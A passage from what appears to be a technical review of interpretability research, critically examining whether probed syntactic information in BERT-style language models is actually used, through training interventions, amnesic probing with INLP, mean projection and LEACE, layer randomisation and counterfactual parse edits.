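| Change in probe score | – | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Change in task score | – | 8 | 17 | 25 | 28 |

The two scores correlate at 0.97, but their changes from one checkpoint to the next correlate at −0.68, so the probe score tended to rise more when the task score rose less. Comparing changes removes a steady trend shared by both scores. However, the changes are noisier than the scores, and four changes are far too few to establish anything.

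Saving more checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same model. Jin and Rinard's p-values imply that their regressions used nine checkpoints, all from one training run, so the data points are far from independent. A p-value below 0.001 shows only that the two scores rose together, which is already clear from the curves.

It would be more informative to compare many training runs at the same step, or to delay one ability on purpose and see whether the other is delayed too.

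### Reassigning the meanings of commands

The probe might also have succeeded by learning to run the program itself. It is trained on examples of the correct robot positions, so it could have learned to work them out even if the model's internal states contained only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. Probe scores could still rise during the model's training if the list became easier to read.

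Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. They kept the programs the model had written and its internal states from when it wrote them. They then ran the same programs from the same starting grids under new rules, which gave new robot positions, and trained a new probe to predict these positions from the old states. If the states contained only a list of commands, the new probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the first probe learned the original ones. If the states already encoded the robot's original position, the new position would be harder to predict, because the probe would have to work it out from the original one.

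They tried two sets of new rules. The first swaps left and right turns. The second reassigns all five commands so that, for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. The table gives the end-of-training probe scores for the robot's current state.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
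| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. Swapping left and right lowered scores less, as expected, because it only mirrors the robot's path unless an obstacle is in the way. A probe with hidden layers can probably learn much of that conversion. The comparison also removed the misleadingly high scores from the first half of training, because the probes did about equally well with the original and swapped meanings during that period, leaving a difference close to zero.

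For this to be a fair control, the new meanings must not be harder to predict in the first place. In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard work out what fairness requires. Let $\text{acc}(A,B)$ be the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from programs with meanings $A$ and the probe is trained and tested on meanings $B$. Write $O$ for the original meanings and $R$ for the reassigned ones. The contribution of the model's training is

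$$\text{acc}(O,O) - \text{acc}(R,O)$$

Measuring this directly would mean training a second language model on programs with the reassigned meanings, which is expensive. Jin and Rinard show that retraining only the probe is enough if two conditions hold:

$$\text{acc}(R,R) \ge \text{acc}(O,O), \qquad \text{acc}(O,R) \ge \text{acc}(R,O)$$

If the probe does better on the original meanings than on the new ones, then $\text{acc}(O,O) > \text{acc}(O,R)$. By the second condition, $\text{acc}(O,R)$ is at least $\text{acc}(R,O)$. So $\text{acc}(O,O) > \text{acc}(R,O)$, which means the model's training made a positive contribution. The first condition gives the same result with the roles of $O$ and $R$ exchanged.

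Swapping left and right should come close to meeting both conditions, because the new world mirrors the old one and should be about equally hard to learn. The full reassignment is less likely to meet them. Four of its five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the original language, so the robot's direction changes more often and may be harder to predict. The smaller drops in the middle column are therefore better evidence than the larger drops in the right column. They show that some of the probe's accuracy comes from what the model learned about the original commands, but for the two-layer probe the difference is only 1.7 points.

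Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model might be recalling grids from its training texts. The shortest training programs had six commands, so the texts never included the result of running only one to five. The two-layer probe still gave the robot's position correctly 93% of the time after one command and 75% after five.

The control addresses the probe's own contribution but not the shared trend. The advantage of the original meanings over the new ones also grew as the programs improved, but this is again two measures rising together. The experiment also did not alter the encoding to see whether the model would write worse programs.

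This method would also be difficult to apply to grammar. Reassigning the meaning of a command gives a definite new result for every program, but Jin and Rinard point out that for a property like part of speech, it may be impossible to say what the text would look like if that property were different.

### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on a syntactic structure during BERT's training. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which set how much each word's vector takes from the vectors of other words. In BERT, some heads come to focus on grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this focus by finding the head that best identifies each type of link and counting how often these heads give the most attention to the right word.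 This gives an attachment score much like that of a parse-tree probe, but without a trained classifier.

In ordinary training runs of BERT, this score jumped at about the same point each time. BLiMP accuracy began to climb soon afterwards, and the model's word prediction improved sharply over the same period, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. This order suggests that syntactic attention makes grammatical judgements possible. But among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights and training data order, attachment scores didn't correlate with BLiMP accuracy or with word prediction.

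To test for a causal role, Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$. The score $\gamma$ is the strongest attention from one word to the other in any head, plus the strongest attention in the opposite direction. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses attention along grammatical links by penalising it, while a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. An automatic parser produced the links.

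They trained three models with each setting. The table gives averages after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. GLUE and BLiMP scores are in per cent, and lower loss is better.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (100,000 / 300,000) | GLUE (100,000 / 300,000) | BLiMP (100,000 / 300,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 / 1.55 | 74 / 74 | 74 / 75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 / 1.76 | 69 / 73 | 67 / 62 |
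| Promoted throughout | 2.39 / 2.17 | 59 / 63 | 74 / 77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 / 1.55 | 74 / 75 | 75 / 76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention hurt grammatical judgements, and more training didn't repair the damage. GLUE scores mostly recovered, to one point below the ordinary models' scores. The models evidently did well on GLUE by other means, or learned what they needed during fine-tuning. Promoting syntactic attention left BLiMP scores about the same or slightly higher, but GLUE scores fell by 11 to 15 points and word prediction became much worse. So a model can have more syntactic attention and good grammatical judgements and still be worse for most purposes.

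The numbers are imprecise because each setting has three models. After 300,000 steps, the 13-point gap on BLiMP between ordinary and suppressed models was less than twice its standard error of about 7 points. The 7-point gap after 100,000 steps was statistically significant in a one-sided test.

When Chen and colleagues temporarily suppressed syntactic attention, they could move the jump in attachment scores to a different point in training, and the improvement on BLiMP still came after it. This is much more persuasive than two curves rising in a single run, because a shared time trend wouldn't make the BLiMP improvement move with the jump in attachment scores.

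Stopping the suppression after 3,000 steps gave the models a slight advantage in word prediction at 100,000 steps, but this was gone by 300,000. With longer suppression, the jump in attachment scores shrank and eventually disappeared. Chen and colleagues propose that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, relying on more distant words. Models trained with suppression began to learn this strategy at around 6,000 steps, and stopping the suppression while they were learning it produced the worst models.

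It is less certain that syntax itself is responsible. Words with a grammatical link are often next to each other, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed models did attend less to them. Any damage to short-range attention might lower BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related factor could be responsible, but think their penalty is specific enough to make a link with syntax likely. Penalizing attention between equally close words with no grammatical link would help separate the two explanations.

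Syntactic information can also take forms other than attention patterns. A suppressed model might still encode parse trees in its word vectors, where a structural probe could find them. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) found that in fully trained models, syntactic information remains available by other routes after heads that link verbs to subjects are disrupted.

Despite these doubts, the experiment gives a concrete example of a property that probably contributes to performance without correlating with it across finished models. All 25 BERT models had developed syntactic attention, and small differences in its strength had no visible effect on BLiMP scores, but preventing it from developing did affect them. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention may only have to pass a threshold for grammatical abilities to appear. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment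 on the encoding that Agarwal and colleagues probed in their 32 models.

### Training on explicit structure

If better syntax improves performance in general, teaching a model more syntax should raise its scores on other tasks. One way to test this is to train the model on an artificial language with nested structure before ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this with a language of matching brackets. A 500-million-parameter model scored 79.6% on BLiMP after training on web text alone and 79.0% when the bracket language came first. Any benefit from this kind of training doesn't seem to come from better grammar.

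In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) put parse trees into the training text. In *Cats chase mice*, for example, labelled brackets mark the sentence and its verb phrase, and the model learns to predict the brackets as well as the words. The brackets make each text more than twice as long, so the model does more computation per sentence. To control for this, Wang and colleagues trained one model on text with the same brackets in shuffled positions and another on text with a meaningless pause token after every word token.

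The table gives results for models with 100 million parameters trained on BBC news. The summarisation score measures overlap with human-written summaries, and the question-answering task consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Both scores come from fine-tuned models.

| Training text | BLiMP | Summarisation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 70.8 | 22.0 | 66.7 |
| Words and parse trees | 81.0 | 22.8 | 68.1 |
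| Words and shuffled brackets | 67.8 | 21.6 | 68.1 |
| Words and pause tokens | 70.9 | 22.4 | 62.0 |

Parse trees raised BLiMP accuracy by ten points, and neither control (shuffled brackets or pause tokens) did, so the gain must come from the structure rather than the extra tokens. On question answering, shuffled brackets helped just as much as real trees. Real trees did best on summarisation, but they beat plain text by only 0.8 points, and pause tokens alone gave about half of that gain. When the model had 500 million parameters, trees again raised BLiMP accuracy by ten points, but question answering was slightly worse than with plain text.

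The tree-trained models depend on an external parser for trees of both the training text and the test sentences in multiple-choice tasks. Even with this help, their advantage on general tasks didn't last as the models grew. At one billion parameters, the best tree-trained model still did better on tests of syntax, but it averaged about the same over eleven downstream tasks as a model trained with pause tokens.

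## Removing information or layers from a trained model

Researchers can also test whether a trained model uses a property by removing it and checking what the model then gets wrong. A model that lacks one kind of information during training may learn to do without it, but a trained model with fixed weights cannot. Most experiments in this section therefore edit a model's internal states and leave its weights unchanged. One instead replaces whole layers with random weights and then fine-tunes the model.

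### How amnesic probing works

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues reason that if a model uses parts of speech to predict words, it should predict words less well without them. They remove the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020) for removing attributes such as gender from word vectors. The test has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the internal states at one layer.
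2. Delete the part of every state that the probe reads.
3. Train a new linear probe on what is left. It can often still beat guessing, because several directions in the states may carry the same information. Delete the part that this probe reads too.
4. Repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the edited states through the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

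The deletion is a projection. If the probe has a single weight vector $w$, the edited state is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{T}h}{w^{T}w}\,w$$

If a state is $h = (3, 1)$ and a probe has the unit-length weight vector $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the probe's score is $w^Th = 2.6$. Subtracting $2.6w$ from $h$ gives $h' = (1.44, -1.08)$, for which the score is 0. The subtraction doesn't change the part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$.

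A probe that chooses among several labels has one weight vector per label. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix $W_i$, the projection for round $i$ is $P_i = I - W_i^{+}W_i$, where $W_i^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_i$. After $m$ rounds, the edited state is

$$h^{\neg Z} = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1 h$$

where $\neg Z$ means "without property $Z$". Each round can delete as many directions as there are labels, so the total can become very large. Eighteen rounds with 41 labels come to 738 directions, and a state in BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has only 768 dimensions.

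Deleting that many directions could harm the model whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues use two controls. In the first, they delete the same number of random directions. If this does as much harm as deleting the property, there is no evidence that the model uses it. In the second, they give the correct ("gold") labels back by attaching a vector of 32 numbers to each edited state, with a different vector for each label, and retraining the model's output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss came mostly from the missing property and not from other information that INLP deleted by accident.

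### Six properties in BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties of words in BERT-base. Dependency labels give the type of grammatical link between a word and the word it depends on. Part-of-speech tags come in a fine version with 45 labels and a coarse one with 12. Named-entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places. The last two properties are whether a phrase starts at the word and whether one ends there. The table gives results for the final layer, in per cent. The unedited model predicts 94.1% of words correctly on the data for dependency labels and part-of-speech tags, and 94.0% on the data for the other three properties.

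| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Without random directions | With gold labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
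| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe decodes phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. But removing this information from the model slightly improves word prediction. This is the study's clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the model's last step doesn't need.

The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret. Deleting them lowers accuracy by 87 points, but deleting 738 random directions lowers it by 82, so at most about five points can be attributed to the labels themselves. The evidence for parts of speech is much better. Deleting fine tags leaves accuracy 44 points lower than random deletion does, and deleting coarse tags leaves it 28 points lower.

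The unedited model scores 94% because its input includes the word it has to predict. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with that word hidden, as in BERT's pre-training, and the unedited model's accuracy fell to about 57%. Deleting coarse tags lowered it to 33%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 55%. Deleting phrase starts and phrase ends now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than deleting random directions did. For dependency labels, INLP deleted 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of the space, so the test was uninformative.

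Elazar and colleagues also deleted information from earlier layers. With the word hidden, deleting phrase boundaries did the most harm around layers 5 to 7, so BERT may use them in its middle layers but not at the end. Probes decoded coarse tags best towards the last layers, but deleting the tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layer where a property is easiest to decode therefore isn't necessarily the one where it matters most.

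The effect also varied widely by part of speech, which an average can conceal. When the target word was hidden, deleting coarse part-of-speech tags cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners (words like *the*), but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. English has few conjunctions but thousands of nouns, so knowing that the missing word is a conjunction almost identifies it, while knowing that it is a noun helps much less. After the deletion, BERT predicted a noun or verb in place of 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, compared with 200 before.

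The gold-label control is less conclusive than it looks. With coarse tags restored, the model scores 97.3%, better than the unedited model. But adding labels to unedited states and retraining also raises accuracy by three to four points, so full recovery would mean a score of 97% or 98%. By that standard, fine tags fall about five points short and dependency labels about 24, which suggests that INLP removed a good deal besides dependency labels. Retraining might also repair some of the damage without any help from the labels. A stricter test would retrain the output layer on the edited states alone and compare the result with retraining on the edited states plus labels. When the word is hidden, the gold label also adds information the unedited model lacked, and restoring coarse tags raises accuracy to 66%, nine points above the unedited model.

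### Probing accuracy and the size of the loss

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. They report a Spearman correlation of 8.5 with a p-value of 0.871. The 8.5 must be a percentage (0.085), and it matches the correlation between probe accuracy and the word-prediction accuracy that *remains* after the property is deleted. Using the accuracy *lost* instead gives a correlation of −0.09.

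With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so even a strong relationship could have failed to reach significance. The result also depends on how the two variables are measured. All the correlations below can be calculated from the published figures.

| Probe measure | Measure of importance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Word prediction lost | −0.09 |
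| Accuracy | Loss beyond that from random directions | 0.58 |
| Accuracy above the most common label | Word prediction lost | 0.77 |
| Accuracy above the most common label | Loss beyond that from random directions | 0.52 |

Named entities account for much of the difference between the first and third rows. The named-entity probe's 93.5% accuracy is the highest of the six, but guessing the most common label already gives 86.1% because most words aren't part of a name. None of the four correlations is significant, so the data don't show whether probing accuracy tracks importance. The result for phrase boundaries supports a firmer conclusion, because one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a model must use whatever a probe decodes.

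*Probing via Prompting* reports a similar test on GPT-2 that removes attention heads instead of directions. For each of five properties, the test removes the 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads that matter most for decoding that property, then measures the loss on word prediction (lower is better). The loss rises from 3.42 to between 7.04 and 7.64. Removing random heads raises it to 6.94, so most of the increase comes from losing two thirds of the heads, regardless of which ones. Removing the heads for named entities raises the loss most, and removing those for semantic roles (who did what to whom) raises it least.

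The paper concludes that probing accuracy doesn't reflect importance, but its two rankings agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7. With five data points, only perfect agreement would be statistically significant, so there is too little data to tell whether probing accuracy reflects importance.

### Deleting a property with fewer directions

INLP may take 20 rounds, and its later rounds increasingly remove information unrelated to the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which needs only one round. For each label, the method takes the average state of the words with that label, subtracts the average state of all other words, and projects out the resulting direction. In a test on gender in word vectors, one projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly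 chosen words less.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the theory behind this, proving that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average state. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output for a label equals its output for that label's average state, so its average output is the same for every label. With the convex loss functions that researchers normally use to train probes, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss, so the probe does no better than a constant guess.

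Many edits make the averages equal. The LEACE method picks the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - S^{+} Q\, S\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all states. The matrix $S$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, $Q$ keeps only the directions in which the labels' averages differ, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original state. Like mean projection, LEACE deletes no more directions than there are labels.

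*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the amnesic test on BERT with all three methods, for dependency labels and both sets of part-of-speech tags. Each method lowered probe accuracy to within a few points of the most common label's share, or below it. The table shows the percentage of words the model still predicted correctly after the removal, when those words were visible in the input. The unedited model scores 94.1%.

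| What they deleted | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| The property, with mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

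With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues rightly conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link there, but the control was also flawed. Their INLP runs deleted 779 directions for dependency labels and 765 for fine tags. In a space of 768 dimensions, 779 random directions cover everything, so the control left the model with no information about the word. INLP's directions overlap, so deleting 779 of them removed only 629 independent dimensions, fewer than the control removed.

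The newer methods delete between 12 and 45 directions, and deleting that many at random costs almost nothing. The comparison is therefore much cleaner, and it changes the original findings in different ways:

| Original finding | After the re-examination |
|---|---|
| BERT uses part-of-speech information | Holds, but the loss shrinks from 82 to 23 points for fine tags and from 32 to 4 for coarse ones (with LEACE) |
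| BERT uses dependency labels | Better supported than before, though the loss shrinks from 87 points to 7 |
| Deleting dependency labels does the most harm | Does not hold: fine part-of-speech tags now matter most |
| BERT uses named entities | Not retested |
| BERT's last step doesn't need phrase boundaries | Not retested |

The first three conclusions also hold when the word is hidden. In that setting, using LEACE to remove information about dependency labels lowers accuracy from 57.0% to 48.2%. Removing fine tags lowers it to 37.6%, and removing coarse tags lowers it to 50.4%. Random deletion never lowers it below 56.5%.

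Dobrzeniecka and colleagues left out named entities and phrase boundaries because they couldn't get the original data. They add that retesting these properties would probably reveal little, since INLP gave no clear results for them. But INLP did give a clear result for named entities, where removing the property lowered performance nine points more than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries matter more, because they are the main evidence that a model doesn't always use the information a probe can decode. That finding will probably hold, since INLP usually errs by lowering performance too much, and here it removed the property without lowering performance at all.

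The exact sizes of the losses are less certain. The published figures come from single runs, and for dependency labels, mean projection lowers performance by seven points more than LEACE does, even though both block linear probes. Some of that extra loss probably comes from damage to other information, since LEACE makes the smaller edit.

### Replacing layers with random weights

Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) asked in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* which of BERT-base's 12 layers help it learn a new task. They kept the word embeddings and the first $k$ layers, replaced the weights of all later layers with random numbers, and then fine-tuned the whole network. They did this for every $k$ from 0 to 12 on three GLUE tasks: classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA), and deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI).

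This method replaces the pre-trained weights of particular layers with random ones, then trains the whole network on the new task. The loss in accuracy measures how much those layers' pre-trained weights helped with that task. The network keeps the same number of layers, so a drop can't come from having fewer of them. An untrained baseline also uses random weights, but only the probe is trained.

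Tamkin and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer of the original BERT to do the same three tasks. On all of them, the probe was close to chance for the first six layers. Yet keeping only those six layers and randomising the rest gave much better results after fine-tuning than randomising every layer. The early layers evidently compute something that later layers depend on, even though a linear probe can barely recover the answer from them. Probing each layer shows where the answer becomes readable, which may be well after the layers that do the most useful computation.

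How much each layer helped depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 5,000 or 50,000 examples, most of the benefit came from the early layers, perhaps because the network had enough data to relearn what the later ones did. With 500 examples, the benefit of each layer followed the probe scores much more closely. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on little data resembles probing, because the weights hardly change before the network starts to overfit. If so, probe scores should be more informative about a model's performance after fine-tuning when labelled examples are scarce.

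Tamkin and colleagues also randomised three neighbouring layers at a time, using 5,000 examples. For QNLI, almost all the benefit of pre-training was in the first four layers. Sentiment classification suffered most when the middle layers were randomised, and for CoLA the losses were spread more evenly. Randomising a single layer made little difference, except for the first layer on CoLA. Individual layers may still matter, because neighbouring layers may do overlapping work and fine-tuning can compensate for one randomised layer. When they kept all the pre-trained layers but shuffled their order, performance fell to little better than with random weights, so the layers depend heavily on one another.

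The probes in this study predicted the task's own labels rather than parse trees. This makes the mismatch more striking in one way, because the probe and the fine-tuned model were doing the same task. But it leaves open whether the early layers help because of the syntax they encode.

### Editing the parse instead of deleting it

Some sentences have two possible parses. In *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*, the missing word is *were* if she saw both of them falling, and *was* if *the dog* starts a new clause. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used such sentences to test BERT without deleting anything. They trained probes like Hewitt and Manning's to predict either the distance between two words in the parse tree or each word's depth in it. Then they held the probe $p$ fixed and adjusted the internal state $z'$ in small steps, so that the probe's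 output moved towards a chosen parse $s'$:

$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'} L\big(p(z'), s'\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from that parse, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The edited state was then passed through the remaining layers to check whether BERT's choice of word changed to match the parse.

This test can distinguish a model's use of syntactic information from general damage better than deletion can. Almost any large edit will make a model worse, but random damage is unlikely to make it favour *were* when the researchers impose one parse and *was* when they impose the other.

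Edits based on distance probes moved BERT's predictions in the right direction. For the best of these probes, a three-layer network, the two parses led to significantly different predictions for edits at any layer from 4 to 21 of 24. Edits based on depth probes had no consistent effect. In a second BERT model, fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, edits based on either kind of probe had no consistent effect. Yet all the probes parsed well on both models, so accuracy alone would have looked like good evidence of syntactic knowledge in every case.

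Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found a likely reason for the negative results. A model may encode the same syntactic information twice. If the probe learns to read one copy and the model uses the other, an edit guided by the probe has no effect because it changes the copy the model doesn't use. To check for this, they split BERT's 768-number states in half and estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the tree. In the ordinary BERT model, the halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), while the whole state carried only 2.7, so most of the information in one half was also in the other.

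They then trained probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the state at each training step, so the probe must learn to use every copy of the information. With these probes, edits based on depth also worked, and changing the parse changed the question-answering model's answers to questions such as *I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?* When the researchers edited states towards the correct parse of difficult sentences, the model's answers improved.

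Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, but edits made with them had larger effects. Choosing probes by accuracy would therefore have favored the probes without dropout, which were worse at finding what the model uses.

Results still differed between models. In two BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference, no edit shifted the predictions by more than one percentage point. This is limited evidence that the models don't use syntax, because both answered "entailment" to every ambiguous test item, whichever parse was right, so the test was unlikely to detect any sensitivity to syntax. On a second set of items, one model still answered "entailment" every time. The other was already 99% correct, so imposing the correct parse could hardly have improved its accuracy. Imposing the wrong parse on that model would have been more informative.

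### Correlated properties

When an edit does lower performance, the cause may be the loss of something correlated with the property. LEACE makes the average state the same for every part of speech, which also removes any linearly encoded average differences between them in word frequency or sentence position. A drop in performance then shows only that the model uses part of speech or something correlated with it. Better mathematics can't fix this, because the correlations are in the language itself, where nouns and conjunctions, for example, differ in frequency.

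Elazar and colleagues also used INLP to delete the random word labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task instead of a real property. This harmed word prediction more than deleting random directions did, but less than deleting the real property. They reject this test as a control because it removes information about which word is which, which is central to predicting words. Still, the result raises the concern that deleting part-of-speech tags may also blur the differences between individual words.

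*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a more recent method, SPLINCE, which blocks linear probes for one property while preserving the states' covariance with a second label. In principle, researchers could use it to remove part of speech while protecting word frequency. They would have to choose the protected label carefully, because protecting the model's target words, for instance, might preserve the effect that the experiment is meant to detect.

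### Traces that a linear probe misses

INLP, mean projection and LEACE remove only what a linear probe can read. Later layers are nonlinear and may recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later probes lost 17 to 46 points when the deletion was in a layer in the second half of the model. If an early deletion has little effect on word prediction, the model may have rebuilt the property in later layers.

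Applying LEACE at every layer in turn, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing, prevents later layers from restoring the property in linear form, although each extra edit may also do some harm. Other methods aim to remove non-linear traces directly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to decide how to move each state. Others try to make the states statistically independent of the property.

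Full independence is probably too strict a requirement for grammatical properties. A word's identity usually reveals its part of speech, so removing every trace of part of speech would also remove much of the word's identity. Word prediction would then get worse whether or not the model uses part of speech as such.

### Redundant causes

An edit may also have no effect even though the model uses the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

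| Intervention | Output when $X = 0$ | Output when $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. A researcher who switched them off one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Switching off both would reveal the mistake, and so would setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0. This last change resembles Tucker and colleagues' edits, which replace a state with a different value instead of erasing it.

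Large networks contain many such backups, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that unchanged performance after amnesic probing doesn't establish that a model ignores the information. A performance loss well beyond that from removing random directions is good evidence that the model uses the property or something closely tied to it, but the absence of a loss is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

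INLP and LEACE remove every linear copy of a property within a layer, so the duplication that made the earlier counterfactual edits misleading shouldn't affect them. But they don't stop a model from inferring the property from other information. In English, a determiner usually opens a phrase, so BERT could often use part-of-speech information to infer where phrases start after the phrase boundaries are deleted. This could be tested by comparing the loss from deleting both phrase boundaries and part-of-speech tags with the loss from deleting the tags alone.
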